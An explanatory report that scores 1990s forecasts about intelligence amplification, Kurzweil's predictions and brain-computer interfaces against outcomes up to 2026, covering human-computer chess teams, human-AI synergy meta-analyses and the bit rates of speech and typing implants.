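# How 1990s forecasts of brain interfaces, uploading and human enhancement compare with what happened by 2026

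## Which forecasts are scored, and how

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a handful of scientists, engineers and writers made forecasts about the future of intelligence that included dates or figures, and many of those dates have now passed. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued in a 1993 essay that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within a few decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated when computers would match the human brain. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked out in 1989 what it would take to scan a whole brain. Researchers at the British telecommunications company BT forecast a brain implant for 2025. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave years for well over a hundred developments.

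The forecasters considered both building a machine that thinks and raising human abilities. Vinge called the second route intelligence amplification (IA), which covers any improvement in human intellectual performance, whether through tools, networks, implants, drugs or genes. Uploading, which means copying a particular person's mind into a computer, belongs partly to both routes.

### Brains, electrodes and copies

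A human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. One neuron can have thousands of synapses, and the whole brain has about a hundred trillion. Most neuroscientists think learning works largely by changing how strong these synapses are.

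An electrode is a small conductor that picks up the voltage changes neurons produce. On the scalp, it records a blurred sum of signals from many neurons. A fine electrode inserted into the brain's outer layer can pick out single neurons, but implanting it requires surgery. Electrodes can also deliver current to make nearby neurons fire. A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects a person to a machine by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into it. Its bit rate is the amount of information it carries per second. A user who picks one of 32 symbols every second without a mistake sends 5 bits per second, since 32 is 2 to the fifth power, and errors lower the rate. Almost everything known about BCIs comes from patients, so it matters whether a device is used for therapy, which restores a lost or impaired function, or for enhancement, which raises a healthy person above their normal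 ability.

Uploading, technically called whole brain emulation, means running a model of a brain that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its outputs. A chatbot trained on someone's letters would not qualify, however good the likeness. Researchers would first need a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, they slice preserved tissue very thinly, photograph the slices under a microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. The software makes mistakes, and correcting them, mostly by hand, is called proofreading.

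Current artificial intelligence uses deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks only loosely resemble real neurons and were not derived from brain scans.

### The scoring rule

To score a forecast fairly, a scorer has to fix four things before looking at the outcome: the exact claim, the year the forecaster made it, the year it fell due, and an observable, meaning an event or measurement that would settle the matter for somebody with no stake in it. The verdict records whether the claim came true. The delay ratio measures how far off the timing was, by dividing the number of years the event took by the number the forecaster allowed.

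In an invented example, a forecaster writes in 1996 that by 2011 surgeons will be fitting memory implants to at least 1,000 healthy adults a year. The forecast allows 15 years and could be checked against hospital records. Implants for patients with memory loss would not count, however well they worked, because the forecast is about enhancing healthy people.

| Invented claim and outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
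|---|---|---|
| Surgeons reach 1,000 a year in 2008 | Met | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 |
| They reach it in 2020 | Met late | 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6 |
| They reach 400 a year by 2011 and never more | Partly met | At least 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0 for the full claim |
| They have fitted none by 2026 | Missed | At least 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0 |
| The forecaster had written 2031, and there are none so far | Not yet due | None yet |
| The forecaster had written only that memory implants "will matter" | Too vague to score | None |

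Dividing by the time allowed keeps long and short forecasts comparable. A nine-year slip is serious for a fifteen-year forecast (1.6) but fairly minor for a forty-five-year one (1.2). The "at least" figures are minimums that grow every year the event fails to happen. An old forecast with a short deadline will show a higher minimum than a recent forecast with a long deadline even if both events are equally remote, so ranking forecasters by these figures would be a mistake.

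### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The record of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* suggests that checking whether a forecast came true requires detailed rules. The book came out at the end of 1998 and described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, mostly by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing power.

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed wrong, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 102, or 94%, were entirely or essentially correct. John Rennie recounted the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed each prediction and counted 147. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which put 127, or 86%, in the top two grades.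 His score fell by eight points only because he had divided the same text differently and regraded the predictions.

Kurzweil's grading relied heavily on generous readings of his predictions. The book predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marked this correct, citing evidence that included music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. The book also predicted that people would carry or sit near at least a dozen networked computers. He marked that essentially correct after counting the chips in a phone, a camera and a printer, and added that multi-core processors would soon push the number past twelve. He was stricter about self-driving cars. In his reply to a critical Forbes article, largely reprinted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he kept that prediction in the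 "wrong" column because the technology was still experimental, although Google's cars had by then covered more than 200,000 miles.

Rennie complained that interpreting a prediction loosely enough to make it true often makes it uninformative. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, shrinking into clothes and surroundings. This did not literally happen. If he meant only that small devices would take over much of what computers do, the claim was already true when he made it, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. I find no reading in between that is both true and informative, and Rennie found the same problem with several predictions for 2009.

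Kurzweil accused his critics of selection bias, saying they picked out a few failures and ignored more than a hundred successes. He also said his predictions referred to decades, not exact years, so one that came true in 2010 or 2011 was "essentially correct". His favourite illustration is a bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. Kurzweil argued that if a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the money but his vision of the future would still have been essentially right, because his critics expected it to happen centuries later or never.

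This has some merit, and the delay ratio accounts for it. A pass in 2033 would have taken 31 years where he allowed 27, a ratio of 1.15. The verdict would still be "met late", because neither "correct" nor "wrong" would show that the forecast missed its date by only four years.

### The volunteer assessments

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders other than Kurzweil. He split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI. Eighteen people offered and nine did the work, according to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*. Each graded the statements in a separate random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. The instructions asked them to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from believing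 it. Graders were to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt and not to mark statements down for being trivial.

The nine volunteers made 531 judgements. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reported that they chose true or weakly true in 42% of these and false or weakly false in 46%. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the judgements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, chose false or weakly false 57% of the time. Its members picked which statements to grade, and the paper gave their results less weight.

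Armstrong's 42% and Kurzweil's 86% both include predictions that came true late, by 2011, so lateness does not explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations are differences in how they divided the text into predictions, how they read words such as "common" and "typically", and how far they thought each technology had spread. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive given how specific many of the predictions were. Kurzweil's self-assessment worried them because they took it as a sign that he does not make good use of feedback. They advised readers to trust his model of exponential growth in computing more than his personal judgement.

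Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, using the same scale. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them to settle ambiguities by intuition, which was a looser instruction than the first panel had. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages, which appear here beside those for 2009.

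| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 (9 assessors) | Predictions for 2019 (34 assessors) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Forecasts about virtual reality account for much of the poor result. Five statements were marked plainly false by every assessor who graded them, including the predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that an artificial sense of touch would be fully convincing. The best-scoring statement was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

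The drop from 42% to 24% is consistent with two explanations. Kurzweil may have predicted the right developments too early, in which case his score for 2019 should rise over time. Or he may have predicted things that nobody will ever want or manage to build. Percentages taken at a single date can't distinguish between these explanations, which is the main reason for recording a delay ratio for each forecast.

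### Limits of any such score

A percentage also depends on which predictions go into it. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia at 7%. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but explained that Caplan mostly takes the other side of other people's bad bets and sticks to very conservative claims. So a perfect record can reflect caution as much as foresight. Splitting one prediction into several statements can also change the score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would remain mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted these as two statements, so the second could be marked "true" even though the first, more interesting one had failed. The statements are also not independent, because dozens of them rest on the same assumption about computing power and tend to be right or wrong together.

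Selection bias is harder to correct. People still quote the 1990s forecasts that turned out strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong, and have forgotten most of the dull ones. Luu tried to avoid this by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but futurists have to be memorable to get onto it. The verdicts on Vinge, Moravec and the others therefore apply to their particular claims, and are weak evidence of how well technologists in general could predict the future.

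Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' dates for AI looked no different from those of non-experts, and the 2014 paper repeated the finding. Grace traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and wrote that both men agreed. The finding is therefore no reason to mark experts down, but the correction doesn't show that they deserve extra credit.

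Some claims cannot be scored because they depend on a condition that has not been met. Armstrong and colleagues separate these conditional predictions from dated ones. Their example is the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment. Full employment would be evidence against Hanson's claim only after somebody had built such a machine. When a claim is unclear, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could refute, though the forecaster may still object to that version. They also warn against weakening claims one likes or inflating claims one dislikes.

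Careful reading cannot supply a date that a forecast lacks. The claim that engineers could create an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan has no deadline, so another century without success would not refute it. But a scorer can check a forecast of when the scan will be affordable or how much it will cost.

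## People and computers working together without implants: Vinge's 1993 list

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought it very likely that intelligence amplification (IA) was "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI".

His reason was that humans come with the hardest development problems already solved. AI builders must work out what people are and then make a machine that has all of it, while anyone improving a human starts with a mind that works. He offered two precedents from biology, which he admitted were conjectural. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. He didn't want anyone to neglect AI research, since he expected work in each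 field to be useful in the other.

The argument depends on the premise that a machine must reproduce most of what a person is before it can outdo people. If machines can outdo people in some other way, the human head start matters much less.

Seven of the eleven projects Vinge listed needed no surgery and could be done in ordinary computer science departments. The other four were biological: artificial limbs connected to nerves, two kinds of direct link to the brain (for which he estimated data rates), and experiments on animal embryos. He also set a low bar for IA, counting any improvement in people's ability to find or share information as some increase over natural intelligence. He thought someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

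### Scoring proposals that have no dates

Vinge called the items on his list "possible projects", which makes them proposals rather than forecasts. None has a deadline, so none can have a delay ratio, and a strict scorer would mark them all "too vague to score". Some are still specific enough to check whether they happened.

Access to computers and networks away from the desk is the clearest success on the list. Smartphones were on sale within nine years of the essay and are now widespread. Mobile access was also the safest item because, as Vinge noted, its economic advantages were well known and developers were already putting a lot of effort into it.

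Vinge thought the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on the list and that people vastly underestimated its power. Few would dispute that now. But his phrase "a combination human/machine tool" describes the Internet of 1993 as well as that of 2026, and he didn't name any ability its users would have to gain for the forecast to come true.

Vinge wanted group software on local networks that would make a team more effective than its members. He imagined new rules of order that would keep a group on its subject and separate people's expertise from their egos. He also wanted shared databases, which are now routine office tools. It is harder to show that meetings have improved, and he suggested no way to measure that. In art, he hoped for a "greater merging of competence" between machine graphics and human taste. People do something like this when they describe a picture to an image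 generator and then revise the result, but he didn't say how much merging would be enough. He also gave no test for his first item, in which people would steer software through search problems usually left to machines.

Vinge's proposal for two-way decision support is easier to check. He complained that the decision software of his day was too "oracular", and he wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Research systems were still mostly oracular thirty years after Vinge's complaint. Chatbots are closer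 to what he wanted, because users can correct them in plain language and have them try again.

The chess item on Vinge's list is the easiest to check against later events. By 1993, chess programs could beat almost all humans, and Vinge asked how a human could use that power "to get something even better". He suggested allowing human-computer teams into some tournaments.

| Proposal | Can anyone check it? | Outcome by 2026 |
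|---|---|---|
| Human-computer chess teams | Yes, by playing them against engines | Teams were ahead in 2005, with no clear advantage by the early 2020s |
| Network access away from the desk | Yes | Happened |
| Two-way decision support | Partly | Rare in experiments up to 2023, ordinary in chatbots |
| Art made jointly with computers | No threshold given | Image generators are in wide use |
| Group software | No measure given | Shared files are routine, effect on group thinking unclear |
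| Internet as a combined tool | No threshold given | Enormous growth |

### Chess teams from 1998 to the 2020s

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. The next year Kasparov organised the kind of contest Vinge had suggested, and played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, under the name Advanced Chess. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes how each player used a PC with the chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

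Six games are a small sample, and no engine played alone, so the match can't show whether a person with a computer plays better than a computer alone. It does suggest that the player who was weaker at calculation gained more from the computer's help.

A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered, each with several computers. Human-computer teams dominated even the strongest engines, and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer could beat a strong player with a computer by using a better process.

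Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same chess players across conventional, team and engine tournaments. Skill at working with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human's main job was to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed. This is a real but narrow skill that a program could learn.

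In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the teams' moves with that of engines playing alone. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to check every move in 850 performances from the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in a similar number by engines from the same years. The teams chose Stockfish's preferred move more often and took 42 of the top 50 places on that measure, but their average error was slightly larger. So even in the best years of team chess, the teams' advantage depended on the measure. Neither measure captures the value of a human idea that lies beyond Stockfish's calculations.

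The advantage later disappeared, although no single match marks the date. In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament on the Infinity Chess server, an engine finished first and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament is thin evidence, but Marginal Revolution wrote in 2024 that engines had for years been too strong for the team strategy to make sense. Programs had even taken over the job of choosing between programs. Zahavy and his colleagues had combined up to ten chess-playing AI systems into a program that switched approaches when one failed. The combination played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did alone.

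People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for a move and the international federation allows engines. Edwards (2023) described playing this way in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, having just won the 32nd world championship. In one of his earlier games, the engines favoured a line that left White a pawn up in a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different endgame, too far ahead for the engines to evaluate, and won it. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a prepared twelfth move that seemed to lose a piece. A human had thought of the move and a computer had confirmed it, which is very close to what Vinge had in mind.

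Edwards wrote that engines based on neural networks had ended this kind of chess within about two years. Hans Berliner had won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He thought the main hope left for humans was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, and he tried it against Sergey Osipov in the final. His plan needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty. He had to change the plan, and the game ended in a draw.

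Results have become even closer since then. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who won two games and drew one against Hydra in 2005, was organising a tournament to test a new scoring system because the usual tie-breaks could no longer separate the players. The world championship final that ended in 2025 produced ten joint champions.

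Some players disagree that the human has become redundant. A former highly ranked player argued in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* that people still find mistakes in opening books and steer opponents into them, and that they know which engine to consult for which position. The draw rate doesn't refute this, because when nearly every game is a draw, the results can't show whether a human makes a small contribution. The cleanest test would be a long match between an engine and the same engine with a human partner, on equal hardware. Without such a match, the most reasonable dates for when humans stopped adding value are about 2017 for live online play and 2021 to 2023 for correspondence chess. Vinge's "something even better" did exist, and in live play it lasted roughly twelve years from the 2005 tournament.

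### Measured effects of human-AI teams

Outside chess, the best evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Both compare human-AI teams with people working alone, to see whether the AI helped. They also compare each team with whichever partner did better alone. Researchers call it synergy when the team outperforms that partner. This second comparison is the fairer test of "something even better", because without synergy one could simply use the stronger partner.

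The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average team scores higher than about 69% of people working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis covered mostly older, non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

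| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments in 74 papers | 420 papers |
| Team against person alone | +0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both periods, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The two sets of studies barely overlap, which makes their similar results more convincing.

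In one set of experiments discussed in the 2024 paper, people did several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, and the participants came from the same pool. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the results differed because people who are better than the AI at a task also know when to overrule it, while people who are worse at the task overrule it at the wrong times. Across all the experiments in the paper, teams outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when the human was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was.

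Results also varied by task. Teams showed a loss when choosing among fixed options (−0.27) and a gain in open-ended work such as writing or making images (0.19), but the gain is based on only 34 results and the true figure could be zero. That gain is weak evidence, though it is the closest there is to a measurement of Vinge's joint art. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work between person and machine showed more synergy, which gives some support to Vinge's complaint about oracular systems. This is only a correlation, and the researchers call for controlled experiments to test it.

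These averages need to be read with caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, which show no overall effect. The 2026 figure for synergy rests on only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The comparison also puts teams at a slight disadvantage, because picking the better partner after the results are in rewards luck as well as ability. Both analyses leave out tasks that neither a human nor an AI can do alone, where a true partnership would help most.

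Individual experiments with generative AI also had conflicting results, and in some of them people did worse with it. The researchers reversed the sign for measures such as completion time, so a tool that slowed its users down lowers the 2026 average. But they warn that gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality are not interchangeable, and that their estimates don't show how generative AI affects learning, skills or a whole organisation's performance. An employer could not use the +0.53 to predict what would happen in a particular office.

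### Amplified people or supervised machines

A defender of Vinge could reply that all this is IA succeeding under another name. Hundreds of millions of people use software that helps them write, program and look things up, and in the experiments such help usually worked. Vinge expected advances in AI to feed into IA, and he remarked that people developing IA often don't recognise it as IA. He set such a low standard for IA that the reply is correct but nearly impossible to refute, since even a better library catalogue would meet it.

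The opposing view is that the machine now does the work and the person supervises. A simple way to choose between the two descriptions is to remove each partner in turn and see how accuracy changes. In the bird classification task, accuracy falls by 9 points without the AI and by 17 without the people, so those people were using a tool that made them better. With the hotel reviews, accuracy falls by 14 points without the AI but rises by 4 without the people. The people slightly lowered accuracy there, though somebody might still want them involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

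A task can move from the first pattern to the second simply because the machine improves, as chess did between 2005 and the early 2020s. Not every profession will necessarily follow, since chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and many jobs have neither. But the experiments give no sign that better AI has so far made synergy easier to achieve.

The 2026 meta-analysis is itself a borderline case of people and computers working together. The researchers reviewed the literature for the original version in the conventional way. For the new one, AI agents searched for, screened and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The study still depended on people to choose the question and write the protocol, but the agents did most of the work that researchers used to do in a meta-analysis.

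Training with a chess engine makes players stronger even when they compete without a computer, so this form of amplification does pass the removal test. Engines gave children a top-level opponent at home, including in countries with few coaches. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. Kasparov reported that by 2010 young players had broken it another twenty times, and that the youngest had been twelve.

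Vinge was partly right to call IA a "much easier road". Useful IA came early and cheaply, as he expected. As a route to superhuman performance, it has had one long and well-documented trial, in chess, where machines overtook the human-computer teams. He also assumed that building superhuman machines would require working out what people really are, which proved false in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and played nothing like a person, which disappointed some AI researchers who had hoped for a machine with human intuition.

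## How much information a brain link can carry: Vinge's 1993 figures

Vinge gave measurable quantities only for the biological projects on his list. He thought direct links into the brain were feasible at a low bit rate, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking from menus. A connection to the optic trunk, the bundle of about a million nerve fibres that runs from the eye to the brain, might carry about a million bits per second. To build one, engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He thought adding a new high-speed pathway to a developed brain would be much harder, so he suggested giving animal embryos electronic connections and letting their brains grow around them.

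Like the rest of the list, these ideas have no dates attached, so they count as technical judgements. A scorer can still check whether such links work, how much information they carry, and whether that amount would help anyone.

### From electrode to sentence

In the summer of 2023, surgeons put four small grids of electrodes into the brain of a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He was paralysed, and only people experienced at interpreting his speech could understand him. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the implant turns his attempts to speak into text.

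Each grid has 64 electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long, in a strip of cortex that controls the speech muscles. When the man tries to say a word, neurons there still fire, although his muscles barely respond. Wires through the skull carry the voltage at each electrode to a rack of computers, which measure it 30,000 times a second. A filter removes the slow changes in voltage and keeps the fast ones produced by the neurons' pulses, known as spikes. The software counts a spike whenever the voltage swings downward by more than 4.5 times its typical size. It also measures the overall power of the fast signal, which includes spikes too faint to count one by one. Every 20 milliseconds, the software produces two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all.

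These numbers go to the decoder, a neural network trained on sentences that the researchers know the man was trying to say. Every 80 milliseconds it estimates the probability of each of the 39 speech sounds of American English, and of silence. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence. Words appear on a screen while he is still speaking. When he stops, the system re-evaluates the whole sentence, which typically takes about two seconds, and can read it aloud in a voice modelled on his own from before his illness. Because brain signals drift from day to day, the decoder keeps retraining in the background.

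The computers take in 7.7 million voltage readings a second, reduce them to 25,600 numbers a second, and turn those into about one word a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, therefore distinguishes between the capacity of the electrodes, the brain states that software can tell apart, and what a person can use, confirm and express. Vinge's 100 bits per second only makes sense as a rate of expression, because what a patient stuck with menus lacks is a fast way to express themselves.

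### Turning words per minute into bits per second

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, defined the rate of a channel as follows, in the notation of *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*:

R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] ÷ t

Here U(X) is the uncertainty about the message before anyone sees the output, U(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and t is the time taken. Errors lower the rate because they increase U(X|Y).

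Card's participant also steered a cursor by imagining hand movements, and researchers tested him on a grid of 14 by 14 squares. Picking one square out of 196 conveys 7.6 bits. He averaged 2.90 bits per second, equivalent to one correct selection every 2.6 seconds.

The information in text is harder to measure because much of text is predictable. After "q", for example, a reader learns almost nothing from "u". *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses Shannon's estimate that English carries about 1 bit per character and counts five characters to a word, which gives about 5 bits per word.

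In one set of tests, Card's participant silently mouthed sentences shown on a screen, at 49.7 words per minute with 96.5% of the words correct. Without errors, that would be 4.1 bits per second. Not knowing which words are wrong reduces the information by 0.22 bits per word. Not knowing the right word in the 3.5% of cases where one is wrong removes up to 5 bits each time, or 0.18 bits averaged over all words. That leaves about 4.6 bits per word, or 3.8 bits per second, assuming that errors fall at random and that a wrong word gives no hint of the right one. When he voiced the words, accuracy rose above 99% but speed fell to 30.6 words per minute, and the same calculation gives 2.5 bits per second.

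The result depends heavily on what a word is worth, and Vinge didn't say how he was counting.

| How to count a word | Bits per word | 49.7 words per minute, before errors | Speed needed for 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable English, 1 bit per character | 5 | 4.1 bits per second | 1,200 words per minute |
| One of 125,000 equally likely words | 16.9 | 14 bits per second | 354 words per minute |
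| Text as computers store it, 8 bits per character | 40 | 33 bits per second | 150 words per minute |

Nobody talks at 1,200 words per minute, or at 354 for long. A comfortable pace for a lecture is about 160. If Vinge was thinking of uncompressed text, as a computer scientist in the age of dial-up modems might well have been, his 100 bits per second was close to the rate of ordinary speech, and the implant has reached a third of that rate. On Shannon's stricter count, healthy people don't reach 100 bits per second either.

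### Human results from 2004 to 2026

Matthew Nagle, a young man paralysed by a spinal cord injury, became the first participant in the BrainGate trials in 2004. Surgeons placed 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the arm. Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that he could move a cursor, open simulated e-mail, and open and close an artificial hand. His control was shaky, but the trial established that the motor cortex still produces usable signals years after an injury has cut it off from the limbs.

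For the next decade or so, users of implants mostly spelled words letter by letter. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria*, a review of aids for people who cannot speak, describes a patient with late-stage ALS who managed 2 letters a minute with electrodes on the brain's surface, and another participant who reached 27 correct characters a minute by clicking with a cursor. Decoding attempted handwriting later raised the rate to 90 characters a minute. Researchers then turned to decoding speech directly. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares two results from 2023, one of 62 words a minute with a large vocabulary and one of 78 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

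| Published | Participant and implant | Method | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Man with spinal cord injury, 96 electrodes | Cursor | No typing speed | Unsteady control |
| 2021 | Man with spinal cord injury, 192 electrodes | Attempted handwriting | 90 characters (18 words) per minute | 94.1% of characters, 99% with autocorrect |
| 2023 | Woman with ALS, 128 electrodes | Attempted speech, 125,000 words | 62 words per minute | 76% of words |
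| 2023 | Woman after a brainstem stroke, 253 electrodes on the brain's surface | Attempted speech, 1,024 words | 78 words per minute | About 75% of words |
| 2026 | Man with spinal cord injury, electrodes in the motor cortex | Attempted typing with ten fingers | 110 characters (22 words) per minute | 98.4% of words |
| 2026 | Man with ALS, 256 electrodes | Attempted speech, 125,000 words | 49.7 words per minute | 96.5% of words |

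Progress since 2023 has been in accuracy, which matters because a transcript with every fourth word wrong is of limited use. Subtracting errors in the way shown above gives 3.1 bits per second for the 62-words-per-minute result, and about 3.8 for both the 78-words-per-minute result and the slower 2026 one.

Card and colleagues report that the man also used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job with it. He produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute. His results at home were less accurate than in the tests. By his own strict grading, 53% of sentences came out entirely right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. His alternatives were much slower, at 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6.3 with a head-operated mouse.

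Vinge was right that a slow link would be very useful, but he set the rate far higher than necessary. About 4 bits per second on the strict count was enough to change this man's life. However, he is one person, and his system needs wires through the skull, a wheeled rack of computers and about 20 minutes of daily setup by carers. The woman in the 2023 trial who had had a brainstem stroke belongs to the group Vinge named.

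Vinge also guessed that surgeons might not have to target neurons precisely, because people are good at learning. The evidence mostly supports him. Card's participant controls a cursor by imagining hand movements, using electrodes that surgeons had placed for speech. The typist in the table, whose results come from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the decoder's design stayed fixed and its accuracy steady while his speed rose, so much of the gain probably came from his own learning. Nature Asia reported that a second participant in the typing study, who has ALS, reached 47 characters a minute. But in speech decoding, the software does most of the learning by adapting to the user's brain,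 a possibility Vinge didn't mention.

Cursors have improved less than speech. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 bits per second for a mouse and under 0.5 for a BCI that needs no surgery. The scoring differs from the grid test, so the comparison with Card's 2.90 is rough. Eye tracking competes more closely with the implant. Card's participant managed only 0.80 bits per second with an eye tracker on the fine grid, but on a coarser grid of 36 large squares he reached 2.59, compared with 1.67 using the implant.

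Companies have announced higher figures. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in 2024 that its first human participant had reached 8 bits per second with a cursor. Its competitor Paradromics claimed more than 200 bits per second in 2025. The company played sequences of tones to sheep and worked out from activity in their auditory cortex which tones they had heard. That rate is twice Vinge's figure, but it measures how much information about a sound the electrodes pick up, not how fast the sheep can communicate.

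Electrode counts in animals can be misleading in the same way. Baines (2023), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes a Neuralink monkey that played Pong with more than two thousand electrodes, about eight times as many as Card's participant has for a 125,000-word vocabulary. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a digest compiled with an AI system, Jhave (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper on a device with 65,536 electrodes, of which 1,024 can record at once. The device worked for up to two weeks in pigs and up to two months in monkeys.

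### Sending pictures into the brain

Vinge's 1 megabit per second was a cautious estimate of what the optic nerve can carry. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 10 megabits per second for the million output cells of the human retina. Zheng and Meister put the ceiling near 100 megabits per second by multiplying a million fibres by 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike.

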